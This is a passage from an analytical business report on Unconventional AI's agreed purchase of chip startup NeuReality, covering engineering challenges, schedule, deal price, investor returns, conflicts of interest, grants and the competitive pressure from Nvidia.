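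Google's figures also show how much the host would have to improve. A thousandth of 0.24 watt-hours is 0.86 joules, which would have to cover everything. The host processors and memory alone used about 216 joules, or 250 times that amount.

Rao is right that this is a systems problem, but NeuReality has not shown savings near the scale required. Its most believable result for large language models, the 60% gain at Cirrascale, came from keeping accelerators busier. That helps much less once the accelerators use almost no power. The energy the host itself uses on each request would then matter most, and NeuReality has published little about that.

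Sending text over the network would use very little of the energy budget. NeuReality's design target for its NR2 network card is 2.5 watts per 100 gigabits a second, or 25 picojoules per bit. A prompt of 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes, so sending it would take about 0.8 microjoules, a millionth of the 0.86-joule budget. This assumes the card is fully used. A card that draws its 40 watts while waiting for prompts would use much more energy per prompt. A model spread over many chips would also send far more data between them than the user sees.

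### From a test chip to a product

A test chip only has to show that a circuit works, but every unit of a product has to work inside a server that somebody else can install and run. NeuReality has been through most of the stages between the two at least once.

| Stage | What the engineers do | What NeuReality has done |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Describe the circuits, license ready-made blocks, lay out the chip | NR1, a 7-nanometre digital chip with Arm cores; NR2 in development |
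| Verification | Look for faults in simulation before paying a foundry | Tested the idea on programmable chips, then verified the NR1 |
| Manufacture | Send the design to a foundry and test what comes back | Sent the NR1 to TSMC in 2023 |
| Packaging | Mount the bare silicon in a case that connects it to a board | Must have arranged this for the NR1, which it sold on cards |
| Boards | Supply power, cooling and connections | NR1-M card and NR1-S server |
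| Drivers | Write the software through which an operating system controls the chip | A development kit and networking software for the NR1 |
| Scheduling software | Decide which chip handles which request | A hardware scheduler in the NR1, then the NEXUS operating system |
| Volume production | Make thousands of units, keep faults rare, support customers | Little public evidence |

As a company, NeuReality has the least experience in volume production, though its founders have more from earlier jobs. Innovation Israel lists the company at the "initial revenues" stage. According to NeuReality's *About Us*, Moshe Tanach led complex wireless and networking products to mass production at Marvell and Intel. Startupim's *NeuReality News* reports that NeuReality hired Ilan Avital from Intel as head of research and development while preparing to commercialise the NR1, because he had already taken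 data-center networking products to market. The founding team are the only people the companies have named as expected to move, so it is unclear whether Avital is one of the 40.

The team's other gap is analog design, since all NeuReality's chips are digital. Engineers verify a digital chip by checking that it produces the right ones and zeros, but an oscillator chip has no single right output. They have to simulate continuously varying voltages, which is slower, and then judge whether the spread of results is good enough. MeeLan Lee and the others on Unconventional AI's side will have to do that work.

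Analog circuits also complicate manufacturing, because each chip may need calibrating before it ships. Sun and colleagues note that on some hardware, writing and calibrating the couplings between elements is more demanding than updating the separate setting on each element. They say the next step for their own models is testing on fabricated chips, with measured noise and calibration limits. If calibration took one minute per chip, for example, 100,000 chips would occupy one test machine for 69 days. NeuReality's engineers know how to set up production testing for a digital chip, but they would be learning to calibrate analog chips at scale along with everybody else.

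The engineers would also have to work faster than they did on their own chip. The NR1, a conventional design, took roughly three years to go from planning to the foundry and another nine months to reach customers.

### Connecting an oscillator chip to a server

The two companies have not published a joint design, and Rao has described the system only from the outside. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Unconventional AI plans to build everything needed for inference and to operate as a compute provider, selling the output of its own chips. Prompts would come in and answers would go out over a standard network connection.

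Researchers have not settled how best to connect an oscillator chip to a conventional computer. A group at the University of Virginia made a chip with 600 oscillators and about 30,000 adjustable couplings that draws less than 25 milliwatts. One of its designers, Daniel Truesdell, told UVA Engineering that they still needed to "find the best way to interface with a traditional computer". An ordinary host processor can easily draw a thousand times as much power as that chip.

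The following sequence is an inference from how ordinary servers and published oscillator chips work:

1. A network card receives the prompt, and a host processor turns it into numbers.
2. Scheduling software picks an oscillator chip that already holds the right couplings, or loads them into a free one.
3. A driver sets the input, for example by changing how strongly each oscillator is pulled towards a reference phase, and starts the run.
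4. The oscillators interact, and converters turn their final phases into numbers.
5. Digital circuits finish the job. For an image, that means running the decoder. For text, it probably means choosing a token and starting another run.
6. The network card sends the answer.

The NR1 already receives requests, queues them and returns answers for other companies' accelerators. NeuReality's engineers have therefore designed a system around a chip they did not make, and Unconventional AI wants them to do so again.

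That experience could be most useful for timing. Wang estimates that one run of a small image generator takes 10 microseconds, so a chip could do up to 100,000 runs a second. A scheduler has to start each run and collect the result. An operating system can take several microseconds just to respond to a signal from a device, so a scheduler running as ordinary software would leave the oscillators idle much of the time. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem on real hardware and greatly reduced it with a small dedicated controller. NeuReality's NR1 has a dedicated hardware scheduler for the same reason, though it manages GPUs and similar accelerators, whose jobs usually last much longer.

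Collecting the results would be fairly easy. Reading 4,096 one-byte phases 100,000 times a second produces 3.3 gigabits of data a second, and each of the NR1's two ports carries 100 gigabits a second.

Switching between models would be harder. A full set of couplings for 4,096 oscillators takes up 8.4 megabytes, and sending it through one of those ports takes 0.67 milliseconds, as long as the chip takes to do 67 runs. A chip that loaded a new model for every picture would be computing 1.5% of the time. If the scheduler collected 1,000 requests for the same model and ran them together, the chip would be computing 94% of the time, but some users would wait longer. NeuReality's scheduling software makes this kind of trade-off between waiting time and efficiency for GPUs.

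The existing software would still need a lot of work. NeuReality says NEXUS covers GPUs and "emerging XPUs", an industry term for other kinds of accelerator, but most of those multiply tables of numbers, as GPUs do, and can run much the same models. An oscillator chip needs its own driver and a program that turns a trained model into coupling strengths. The parts of NEXUS that move cached data for language models may be useless if Unconventional AI's models do not keep such a cache.

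There is also little outside software to borrow. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review of the field, describes the software for general-purpose analog computers as preliminary. It also says that which parts of a large language model suit analog hardware is an open question. The answer determines how often data has to cross between the oscillators and the digital circuits, so NeuReality's engineers can't finalize the connection until Unconventional AI has decided on the model.

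Selling answers instead of chips would make some of this easier. Customers would send prompts without having to know that oscillators were involved, and Unconventional AI would need drivers only for servers of its own design. But it would have to build those servers, find data-center space and keep the service running. In December 2025, TBPN Digest described the first customers as data-center operators who want cheaper tokens, which could mean selling them hardware. The compute-provider plan is more recent, and it gives a team that has built complete servers more to do.

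### The test chips and the schedule

Rao told Nellis that when Unconventional AI raised its $475 million, it expected to spend three years on research and development and five years on developing a product. It is not entirely clear whether the five years include the three, but Rao's December 2025 target of manufacturable hardware within five years suggests that they do. That would put a product at the end of 2030.

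By October 2026, Unconventional AI had developed its first test chip and was close to completing its second. The Next Web wrote in June that no physical chip existed, so the company apparently moved quickly over the summer. Reuters did not report what the first chip contains, how many oscillators it has or how it performed. "Developed" could mean that the design was finished but the foundry had yet to return the silicon.

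If the research did finish two years early and the last two years of the plan stayed the same, a product would arrive around the end of 2028. Rao has not announced a new date, so this is only a calculation. It also assumes that two test chips completed the research, which they probably didn't. Two test chips in the first year may be faster than the company hoped, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unconventional AI Raises $475 Million Seed Round at $4.5 Billion Valuation* reported that the company had planned to test multiple prototypes over several years. TBPN Digest likened the company's budget for building and testing chips to what an AI lab spends on training runs.

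Rao gives the credit to AI tools. The claim is plausible, because much of chip design is writing and checking code, which AI models do well. Several years ago, researchers at New York University designed a chip in conversation with a language model and had it manufactured. One of them, Hammond Pearce, believed such models could "simplify, democratize, and accelerate hardware development", according to NYU Tandon. But that chip was a simple digital processor, and the model's task was to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Oscillators and their couplings are analog circuits, whose design has always been less automated.

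It is much harder to say how much time the tools saved, because Rao did not give Nellis a comparison with the same work done without them. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, about a startup that applies AI to chip design, puts the usual time to design a chip at 12 to 24 months on older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months on the newest. Unconventional AI had a test chip within 11 months of its public launch, which is faster, but Sequoia's figures are for complete products, and a test chip can be a small block of circuits repeated many times. The 2026 evidence for a large speed-up at Unconventional AI is therefore Rao's word. Sequoia has invested in both startups, so it also has an interest in the idea that AI speeds up chip design.

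Sequoia's cost figures suggest a limit on what AI tools can save. It estimates that a 7-nanometre chip costs $200 million to $250 million to design on average, and that human labour makes up 50% to 70% of chip design costs. If AI halved the labour cost, the total would fall by 25% to 35%. The averages are a rough guide for small companies, since NeuReality designed its 7-nanometre NR1 despite raising only $105 million in total, according to Globes.

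AI tools also do little to shorten the months a design spends at the foundry or the time engineers need to measure the chips that come back. As design gets faster, those steps take up a larger share of the schedule. This helps reconcile Rao's statements about faster design and hiring 40 more engineers, because the new engineers' work involves suppliers, test equipment, boards and customers, where the tools have helped less so far.

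### NeuReality's own products and customers

The companies have not said what will happen to the NR1, the NR2 or NEXUS once the deal closes. EconoTimes found all three in NeuReality's list of products on the day of the announcement, with the NR1 under its newer name, AI-CPU. Gilead reported that Unconventional AI is interested in using the networking processors and operating system for its own chips, but this does not commit it to keep selling them.

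NeuReality had planned to mass-produce the NR2 network card in 2027. A team of 40 would struggle to finish that card, support the NR1, expand NEXUS and bring an unfamiliar analog chip to production. The reported cuts in sales and marketing suggest, but don't confirm, that outside sales will end first.

Unconventional AI's ownership makes those sales harder in any case. NeuReality pitched itself as working with everybody. AIwire's *NeuReality* page describes the NR1 as pairing with any GPU or AI accelerator, and Qualcomm was both a partner and a supplier for NeuReality's published tests. NeuReality would now belong to a company that wants to replace those accelerators. If Unconventional AI starts selling computing itself, the smaller cloud companies that NEXUS was meant for would be buying software from a future competitor.

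The NR2 is the most likely to be kept in some form, because a data center full of oscillator chips would still need to connect them. NeuReality has described the NR1 as a way to drive and manage the GPU, and a controller for oscillator chips would have a similar role. Unconventional AI might therefore reuse large parts of both designs without selling either chip. NEXUS could earn money sooner because it runs on servers that customers already own, but supporting it would take engineers away from the work Rao bought the company for.

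NeuReality's named deployments were trials, and neither company has announced how long it will support them. A customer testing a few NR1 servers can go back to ordinary hosts without much trouble, but one that had built a service around them would want a written support commitment.

### Nervana and Habana

Rao was previously part of an acquired chip team that lost its product. Intel bought Rao's first company, Nervana, in 2016 for more than $400 million, according to Nellis. Nervana was designing an accelerator for training AI models. Intel delayed it, kept the first version as a development chip for selected partners, and did not present commercial Nervana chips for training and inference until November 2019.

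A month later, Intel agreed to buy the Israeli company Habana Labs for about $2 billion. Habana also made training and inference chips, which shared one architecture. Early in 2020, Intel stopped developing the Nervana training chip and limited the inference chip to existing commitments. Rao left Intel that year. Tzvika Shmueli, one of NeuReality's founders, had been a vice president at Habana, so the new deal brings together people from both Nervana and Habana.

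NeuReality's position now resembles Nervana's in 2016. A larger company is buying a small team with a design that has not yet sold in volume, and the buyer will decide whether that design still fits its plans. Nervana's engineers spent more than three years at Intel before it dropped their training chip. Unconventional AI could drop the NR2 much sooner, since it has only a few dozen people and cannot comfortably run two chip programmes.

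But Intel dropped Nervana's chips because it had bought a direct substitute, and its management had to choose between two teams of engineers, each defending its own accelerator. That particular conflict is unlikely here because NeuReality and Unconventional AI work on different parts of the server, so neither company's chip makes the other's redundant. Rao also knows this team unusually well from serving on NeuReality's board.

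The larger risk is that the oscillator chip disappoints. NeuReality's engineers would then have built a server around an accelerator that nobody wants, perhaps after letting their own products lapse. When Nervana's chips fell behind, Intel could afford to spend $2 billion on a replacement. Unconventional AI launched with only $475 million, has spent some of it on test chips, and is about to spend more of it on this purchase.

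## What was paid and who gains

The companies have not disclosed how much Unconventional AI will spend on NeuReality. The dollar figures in the press all appear to come from the same market estimates.

### The price estimates

Globes reported a range of $150 million to $200 million, and other headlines used different parts of it. Gilead's Hebrew headline gives "about $200 million", while NEWSru.co.il's omits "about". *אקזיט לניוריאליטי הישראלית* ("An exit for Israel's NeuReality"; Fialkov, 2026) gives "more than $150 million" in its headline but repeats the full range in the text as the prevailing market estimate. These stories don't confirm one another, and $200 million is the top of a range rather than a reported price.

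Even if the exact terms were known, the deal's value would be partly a matter of opinion, because Unconventional AI is paying some of the price in its own shares, which do not trade on a stock exchange. In a hypothetical $200 million deal paid half in shares, the sellers would end up with $150 million if the shares turned out to be worth half their assumed value, and $300 million if they turned out to be worth double. The headline price of a startup also sometimes includes bonuses for employees who stay, which do not go to investors.

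### How much NeuReality raised

NeuReality announced three funding rounds, the first in an announcement carried by AIwire, the second in NeuReality (2022), and the third in NeuReality's *Europe Leaps Ahead in Global AI Arms Race* (2024). Globes reports another round, from July 2023, which it found in the investment database PitchBook.

| Date | Amount | Main investors | Total raised, according to NeuReality |
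|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | $8 million (seed) | Cardumen Capital, OurCrowd, Varana Capital | – |
| December 2022 | $35 million (Series A) | Samsung Ventures, Cardumen, Varana, OurCrowd, XT Hi-Tech | $48 million |
| July 2023 (PitchBook) | $37 million | Cardumen, XT, Varana | – |
| March 2024 | $20 million | European Innovation Council (EIC) Fund, Varana, Cleveland Avenue, XT, OurCrowd | $70 million |

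Company databases mostly add up the announced rounds. Parsers VC and Startupim both give $63 million, the sum of rounds of $8 million, $35 million and $20 million. Startup Intros' *Seed funding round for NeuReality raising $2M in February 2021* gives $57 million because it includes only $2 million for the seed round. NeuReality's own total in March 2024 was $7 million more than its announced rounds combined, so it must have raised some money without announcing it separately.

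The $105 million total in Globes is harder to explain. Globes' *Israeli chip co NeuReality raises $20m, including from EU's EIC* (March 2024) gave the same $70 million as the company, so the newspaper's total rose by $35 million in two and a half years with no new round announced.

Globes may have counted the Series A twice. The July 2023 round was almost the same size, and all three of its lead investors had taken part in the Series A. The Series A also seems to have come in stages, since Parsers VC lists a June 2022 press release about it from Cardumen, six months before NeuReality's. If the last stage came in July 2023 and brought the Series A from $35 million to $37 million, NeuReality's total would have risen from $48 million to $50 million, and the $20 million round in 2024 would have brought it to $70 million. If the $37 million was a separate round, the total would be $105 million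 (48 + 37 + 20).

These matches make double counting the more likely explanation, but they do not prove it. NeuReality kept developing chips and software for two and a half years after March 2024, and it might have raised another $35 million privately to fund that work.

The estimated price is 1.4 to 1.9 times the money raised if NeuReality raised $105 million, and 2.1 to 2.9 times if it raised $70 million. Either way, Fialkov is right that investors as a group would get back more than they invested. Each investor's return depends mostly on when they bought.

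### Early and late investors

According to Globes, some investors bought shares in 2020, when NeuReality's valuation was $12 million. PitchBook lists a valuation of $220 million for July 2023. Dividing the estimated price by each valuation gives a rough return.

| Valuation when the investor bought | Return if the price is $150 million | Return if the price is $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million (2020) | 12.5 times the money | 16.7 times the money |
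| $220 million (2023) | 0.68 times the money | 0.91 times the money |

These figures leave out dilution. When a company sells new shares, each existing shareholder owns a smaller part of it. Suppose someone paid $120,000 for 1% of NeuReality in 2020, and later rounds reduced that stake to 0.6%. It would now fetch $900,000 to $1.2 million, still 7.5 to 10 times the original investment.

Dilution also makes the late investors' position slightly worse. If NeuReality issued the $20 million of shares in 2024 at the 2023 share price, the company would have to sell for $240 million, not $220 million, for the 2023 investors to break even.

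Investors probably did not put in all of the seed money at a $12 million valuation. At that valuation, $8 million would have bought at least 40% of the company, which is a lot for a seed round. The $2 million that Startup Intros lists would have bought roughly a sixth, so investors may have put in that part in 2020 and the rest later at a higher valuation.

Globes names Varana, a Colorado private equity firm founded by Ezra Gardner, as the biggest winner. Varana was NeuReality's first investor and is its largest shareholder, but it also bought in every later round, so its average return will be lower than the return on its first shares. For example, an investor who put in $1 million at the $12 million valuation and $3 million at the $220 million valuation would get back $14.5 million to $19.4 million before dilution, or 3.6 to 4.8 times the $4 million invested. OurCrowd also bought both early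 and late. Individuals invest in startups through its platform, so part of the gain will go to them.

Late investors in NeuReality could still recover their money if Unconventional AI's shares rise. At a price of $150 million, half of it in shares, Unconventional AI's valuation would have to rise from $4.5 billion to about $8.7 billion for someone who invested at a $220 million valuation to break even. At a price of $200 million, it would have to reach about $5.4 billion. Globes presents the shares as an attraction of the deal because they give NeuReality's investors and employees a stake in a company backed by Bezos and several large venture firms. Part of their return also depends on a chip that nobody has yet shown to save energy.

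### Who gets paid first

Venture investors rarely hold the same kind of shares as founders and employees. Their shares usually come with a liquidation preference, a right to receive a set amount from the sale of the company before ordinary shareholders get anything. The amount is most often what the investor paid for the shares.

Under the more common version, the investor takes either that money back or a normal share of the price, whichever is worth more. Under a more generous version, called participating, the investor takes the money back and also gets a share of what is left. Some agreements pay the latest investors first, while others pay all investors at the same time.

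Suppose that the 2023 investors paid $37 million for 16.8% of the company, at the $220 million valuation, and that only they have a liquidation preference.

| Terms | They receive at $150 million | They receive at $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | $25.2 million | $33.6 million |
| Money back or a normal share | $37 million | $37 million |
| Money back and a share of the rest | $56.0 million | $64.4 million |

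So at the same price, these investors could lose a third of their money or gain 50%. Any extra money they receive comes out of the other shareholders' share. At $150 million, the ordinary money-back right would leave the other shareholders with $113 million instead of $124.8 million, or about 9% less.

If every investor had a simple money-back right, their claims would total at most $105 million. That is less than even the low estimate, so all of them could recover what they paid, with something left for the founders and staff. But some preferences entitle investors to two or three times their original investment. At twice the investment, the claims could reach $210 million, more than even the high estimate, leaving nothing for the founders and staff.

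Neither company has published the terms of NeuReality's shares, so it is impossible to tell whether the 2023 investors will lose money. Gilead writes that the deal is far from past expectations of NeuReality's value, which can be true even if every investor gets their money back.

### What it costs Unconventional AI

At $200 million, the purchase would equal 42% of the $475 million that Unconventional AI raised if it paid entirely in cash, or 4.4% of its $4.5 billion valuation if it paid entirely in shares. At $150 million, the figures would be 32% and 3.3%. Nellis reported a mixture of cash and shares, but the companies have not given the proportions.

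| Part paid in cash | Cash needed | Part of the $475 million | Shares issued, as part of the $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $37.5–50 million | 8–11% | 2.5–3.3% |
| 50% | $75–100 million | 16–21% | 1.7–2.2% |
| 75% | $112.5–150 million | 24–32% | 0.8–1.1% |

Unconventional AI still has to pay for several more test chips, so the difference between the first and last rows matters a great deal. Paying in shares saves cash but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

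The valuation does not seem to have changed since December 2025. In July 2026, the jobs site TrueUp still listed $4.5 billion and no later round, and Nellis used the launch figure in October. More money may have been coming. *Unconventional AI confirms its massive $475M seed round* (Temkin, 2025) reported that Rao described the $475 million as a first installment towards as much as $1 billion. No second installment has become public.

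The two sides could also have agreed on a different valuation of Unconventional AI for this deal. $100 million of shares is 2.2% of the company at a valuation of $4.5 billion but would be 1.1% at $9 billion, and NeuReality's shareholders would then be taking more of the risk that the oscillator chip fails.

The price works out to $3.75 million to $5 million for each of the about 40 people who are joining. The buyer also gets the NR1 and NR2 designs and the NEXUS software, but it would have little use for most of them without the people who built them. Startupim lists only one patent for NeuReality. The price looks less steep given that NeuReality's engineers have already designed a 7-nanometre chip, which Sequoia estimates costs $200 million to $250 million.

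### Rao's interest on both sides

Rao runs Unconventional AI and was an early investor in NeuReality. Globes lists Rao among NeuReality's backers at the $12 million valuation. Rao joined NeuReality's board in February 2021, and the company still described Rao as a board member and early investor in March 2024. Nellis writes that Rao "served on" the board, which suggests that Rao has left it, but doesn't say when.

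Rao stood to gain from a high price as an investor in NeuReality and from a low one as a shareholder in Unconventional AI. Which interest was larger depends on the size of each stake, and neither is public. For example, if he held 1% of NeuReality and 10% of Unconventional AI, raising the price by $10 million would bring him about $100,000 and cost him about $1 million. The $10 million he put into Unconventional AI's seed round bought only about 0.2% of the company, but founders normally hold much more than they pay for, so he probably stood to gain more from a low price.

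If so, NeuReality's other shareholders had the most reason to want an independent check of the price. Unconventional AI's investors might instead have worried that its chief executive chose a familiar team without looking hard enough at others. But Rao had years to watch how these engineers dealt with delays and mistakes, which an outside buyer would have to guess from a few weeks of interviews and documents.

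Such overlaps are common among startups. The person with the conflict usually discloses it to both boards and stays out of the negotiations and the vote on at least one side. Directors with no stake in the other company then negotiate and approve the deal. They may also pay an outside firm for a fairness opinion, a written judgement on whether the price is fair to shareholders, or ask shareholders without a conflict to vote separately. Israeli company law requires directors to disclose a personal interest in a deal. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American startups are incorporated, approval by informed directors without a conflict gives a deal considerable protection against lawsuits.

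Both boards approved the purchase, but the companies have not said whether Rao took part in either vote, who negotiated the price, whether anyone gave a fairness opinion, or whether Rao still owned NeuReality shares. Rao is the only investor named as having backed both companies, so the large funds on each side had opposite interests in the price and good reason to check it. Nothing published suggests the companies handled the conflict of interest badly.

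### What happens to the staff

The engineers benefit most from the deal. Globes reports that most of NeuReality's management and R&D staff will move to Unconventional AI, so a few engineers and managers may lose their jobs along with the sales, marketing and finance employees. EconoTimes, citing Globes, reports that the cuts are meant to avoid overlapping roles.

Neither company has confirmed the cuts or said how many people they affect. If NeuReality had 45 employees before the deal and 40 are moving, about five would leave. If it had 65, one of the figures in its Innovation Israel entry, about 25 would. That entry may be out of date, and some of the 25 may have left before the deal.

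Startup employees usually hold options to buy ordinary shares at a fixed price. When a buyer takes over the company, employees normally receive the difference between that price and what an ordinary share fetches. Early employees have the lowest fixed prices and so the most to gain. Those who joined after the 2023 round may get little or nothing, particularly if investors' preferences take a large part of the sale price.

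People who lose their jobs normally keep the options they have already earned but lose the rest, unless the company lets them vest early. Israeli law also entitles most employees dismissed after a year or more to a month's pay for each year worked. For those who stay, buyers often hold back part of the payment for several years, because they gain little from engineers who leave after a few months. The companies have not said whether this deal has such terms.

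### Israeli and European public money

NeuReality took public money from Israel and the European Union. Innovation Israel lists a 2023 award from its R&D Fund and a 2024 award from a programme for pre-product research, but gives no amounts. CORDIS lists the NR1 project under the EIC Accelerator's "blended finance" scheme, which combines a grant with an investment in the company's shares. Globes put the grant at €2.5 million. The EIC Fund made its investment in March 2024 as part of the $20 million round.

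Israel's conditions mainly concern know-how, which is the designs and technical knowledge that a company developed with the grant. The company usually repays an R&D Fund grant through royalties on its sales. It needs the Israel Innovation Authority's approval to move the know-how abroad, and often has to pay to do so. The payment depends on how much of the research the state funded, up to a general limit of six times the grant plus interest. The limit falls to three times if the company keeps most of its research jobs in Israel for several years. For a hypothetical $2 million grant, the limit would be $12 million or $6 million, before interest. Other programmes can have different rules.

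Selling NeuReality's shares to an American company does not in itself transfer the know-how, because the Israeli company would still own it. A new foreign owner generally has to notify the authority and promise to respect the conditions. Transferring the NR2 design to California, however, could require both approval and payment. The plan to keep the engineers in Israel could therefore save money as well as keep the team together.

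The European rules make a similar distinction. Israel takes part in Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that paid for the grant, but the United States is not a full participant. Under some Horizon Europe grants, the EU can object if a company transfers its results, or licenses them exclusively, to a country outside the programme. That right can last four years after the project ends. NeuReality's grant agreement is not public, so it is unclear whether this condition applies. The EIC Fund may also have rights as a shareholder, and it will receive part of the price like the other investors.

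The grants are probably too small to change who gains from the deal, but waiting for approval could delay it. Neither the Israeli nor the European authorities have publicly objected. The EU may still be disappointed if NeuReality is sold to an American chipmaker. Globes reported in 2024 that the EIC Fund had asked to invest after NeuReality won its grant, as part of a strategy of backing companies that reduce dependence on American and Chinese chipmakers.

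## Why NeuReality sold instead of growing alone

Gilead writes in the summary above the Hebrew story in Globes that the deal illustrates how hard it is for Israeli chip companies to grow independently. This is partly true, but NeuReality would have faced most of the same problems in California. Chips are expensive to design everywhere, and Nvidia sells its own version of nearly everything NeuReality made.

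### What a chip startup has to pay for

A chip startup spends most of its money before it finds out whether anyone will buy the chip. Sequoia puts the average cost of developing a 7-nanometre chip at $200 million or more, though small companies often spend less. NeuReality had raised between $50 million and $85 million by September 2023, when it sent the NR1 to TSMC. Hailo, an Israeli designer of AI chips for cameras, cars and other devices, raised $344 million and brought out four generations of products, according to Peddie's *Microchip acquires edge AI leader Hailo* (2026). That is $86 million per generation, including salaries and sales costs.

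NeuReality also went years without revenue, because it took about five years to put a server on sale. In September 2025, it said it employed 80 people in Israel, Poland and the US. If each cost $200,000 a year, which is a guess, payroll alone would be $16 million a year, and the $20 million the company raised in March 2024 would cover 15 months of it.

The company then has to earn back all this spending through chip sales. If a company has spent $90 million and makes $3,000 on each card, it has to sell 30,000 cards to break even, enough for 3,000 servers with ten cards each. A few pilot projects use far fewer cards than that.

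Only a few customers place orders that large. Creative Collaboration reports that Amazon plans to spend $200 billion in 2026 and Google plans to spend $175 billion to $185 billion. Both companies also design their own AI chips. A startup that wins a big customer can end up depending on it. Cerebras, a US maker of very large AI chips, disclosed in its 2024 share prospectus that a single customer, G42 of Abu Dhabi, provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of that year.

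NeuReality also had to keep designing new chips. When it sent the NR1 to the factory, Nvidia's leading GPU was the H100. By August 2026, Nvidia had replaced the H100 with Blackwell and put Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, into full production, while NeuReality did not plan to mass-produce the NR2 until 2027. If the NR2 cost as much as Sequoia's average, NeuReality would have needed two to three times the money it had ever raised. It might again have spent less than the average, but it would still have needed a large new funding round for a product with no sales yet.

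Mistakes in forecasting demand are expensive too. In its annual report, Nvidia warns that customers may postpone buying new architectures, and it records a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments left over when the US restricted exports to China. Nvidia could absorb that charge, but a startup that over-orders chips by a few million dollars may have to lay off engineers.

### NeuReality's customers, partners and revenue

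NeuReality never published a revenue figure, and the "initial revenues" in its Innovation Israel entry could be from a few paid trials.

Of the three organisations named as running trials, only Fidelity would simply have used the servers. Rebellions, a South Korean company that designs AI accelerators, was probably testing whether the NR1 suited its own chips, and Cirrascale was a NeuReality partner.

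The list of partners is longer, with 14 named on an older version of NeuReality's website, including AMD, IBM, Lenovo and Supermicro. But several were its suppliers. TSMC manufactured the NR1, Arm licensed the processor cores, and Synopsys and Cadence sell chip-design software. Lenovo and Supermicro sell servers worldwide and could have brought in far more business than a pilot, but the CORDIS report covering the period to June 2025 mentions no orders from either.

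The same report lists "commercialization and financing pathways" as work still to be done, six years after the company began. It also lists 24 patent families, six of them granted, so Unconventional AI is getting more intellectual property than the single patent in Startupim's entry suggests.

NeuReality may have been shrinking before the sale. It had 80 employees in September 2025, about twice as many as are moving to Unconventional AI. Staff in Poland and the US might account for part of the difference, since Globes reports that the employees who are moving are in Israel. The rest would mean either that people left during the year or that the layoffs are larger than the newspaper's "some personnel" implies.

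NeuReality's NEXUS software had well-funded competitors. Creative Collaboration names three companies that also sell ways to run AI models more efficiently. One of them, Baseten, raised $300 million in a single round, nearly three times the highest estimate of NeuReality's total funding. NeuReality agreed to sell itself seven months after introducing NEXUS, too soon to tell whether the software would have succeeded.

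None of this proves that NeuReality was running out of money. Nellis reported that Unconventional AI went looking for an experienced team, so the offer may have come before NeuReality had decided to sell. But NeuReality's last announced funding round was two and a half years old, and its next chip would be expensive to develop.

### Selling the part in between

NeuReality said that its server "does not compete with GPUs or other AI accelerators" and makes them more productive. Every accelerator company was therefore a possible partner, but NeuReality could only sell to customers whose accelerator supplier let other vendors supply the server.

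Nvidia leaves very little room for a company like NeuReality. It sells GPUs, the network cards and switches that connect them, a host processor called Vera, and software called Dynamo that distributes requests among the machines. A customer who buys a complete Vera Rubin rack gets the host processors and networking with it. In a summary of its March 2026 conference, Nvidia argues that AI agents need a CPU to organise their work and manage memory, and presents Vera as that CPU. NeuReality had planned the NR2's 128-core processor for much the same purpose.

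Like NEXUS, Dynamo can split a request between two kinds of machine, and it is open source, so customers don't have to pay for a licence. NEXUS's main advantage was that it worked with any company's hardware. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced systems in which Nvidia's GPUs process the prompt, Cerebras's chips generate the tokens, and Dynamo coordinates them. The announcement came too late to have influenced the sale, but it shows that NEXUS would have faced competition on mixed hardware as well.

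Nvidia can also outspend any startup. It reported $96.2 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in July 2026, with a gross margin of 75%. That is about $790 million of gross profit a day, enough to pay for the average 7-nanometre chip design every six to eight hours. Its networking business, which the NR2 would have competed with directly, grew 142% in the year to January 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia reports $215.9 billion in FY 2026 revenue*.

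Nvidia invests some of its profit in companies that buy its chips. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that in one fiscal year Nvidia bought $17.5 billion of shares in private companies and other securities that are not publicly traded, up from $1.5 billion the year before. It has also invested in CoreWeave, a specialised AI cloud company. NeuReality hoped to sell NEXUS to such companies, which have an obvious reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

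NeuReality could try to sell to customers who use other accelerators, but many of those were out of reach too. Google and Amazon build their own systems, and AMD sells host processors and network cards alongside its GPUs. That left Qualcomm and startups like Rebellions, and NeuReality worked with both.

The NR1 also made the most financial sense with cheap accelerators. NeuReality told accelerator companies on its website that every dollar spent on their chips required another $3 of surrounding components. That may be true of a server with a few low-power cards, where halving the $3 would cut the total from $4 to $2.50. In a server full of top Nvidia GPUs, the GPUs account for most of the price, so a cheaper host saves a much smaller share of the total. Those customers would still gain a lot from keeping their GPUs busier, but they can achieve some of that by adding CPU cores.

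### How other AI chip companies fared

Many other AI chip companies have sold themselves or licensed their technology since 2024. Their investors' results have ranged from a very large profit to a near-total loss.

| Company | Buyer and date | Price | Raised before | What the buyer wanted | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore (UK) | SoftBank, July 2024 | About $600 million, by press estimates | About $700 million | A team that could design AI chips | The company continues as a SoftBank subsidiary |
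| Enfabrica (US) | Nvidia, September 2025 | Over $900 million | $260 million | Its chief executive and a licence for its networking technology | Nvidia can use it in its own networking products |
| NeuroBlade (Israel) | Amazon, October 2025 | Tens of millions | $110 million | The core engineering team | Independent operations effectively ended |
| Groq (US) | Nvidia, December 2025 | $17 billion | $750 million in its last round alone | A fast inference chip and the people who designed it | Nvidia produces a version, the Groq 3 LPX |
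| Hailo (Israel) | Microchip, closed September 2026 | Tens of millions | $344 million | AI chips for drones, robots and cameras | Joined Microchip's product range |
| NeuReality (Israel) | Unconventional AI, agreed October 2026 | $150–200 million, by market estimates | $70–105 million | Engineers who have finished products | Not announced |

**Enfabrica** is the closest match to NeuReality. It designed a network card for large groups of GPUs, as NeuReality was doing with the NR2. Reuters reported that it had raised $260 million and that its technology could link about 100,000 AI chips before the network slowed down. Blackwood, in *Rochan Sankar joins Nvidia networking team*, says Nvidia paid more than $900 million in cash and shares, about 3.5 times what investors had put in. A company can therefore do very well with a part that sits between accelerators, at least if the buyer is Nvidia,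 which can put the technology into systems it already sells in huge numbers.

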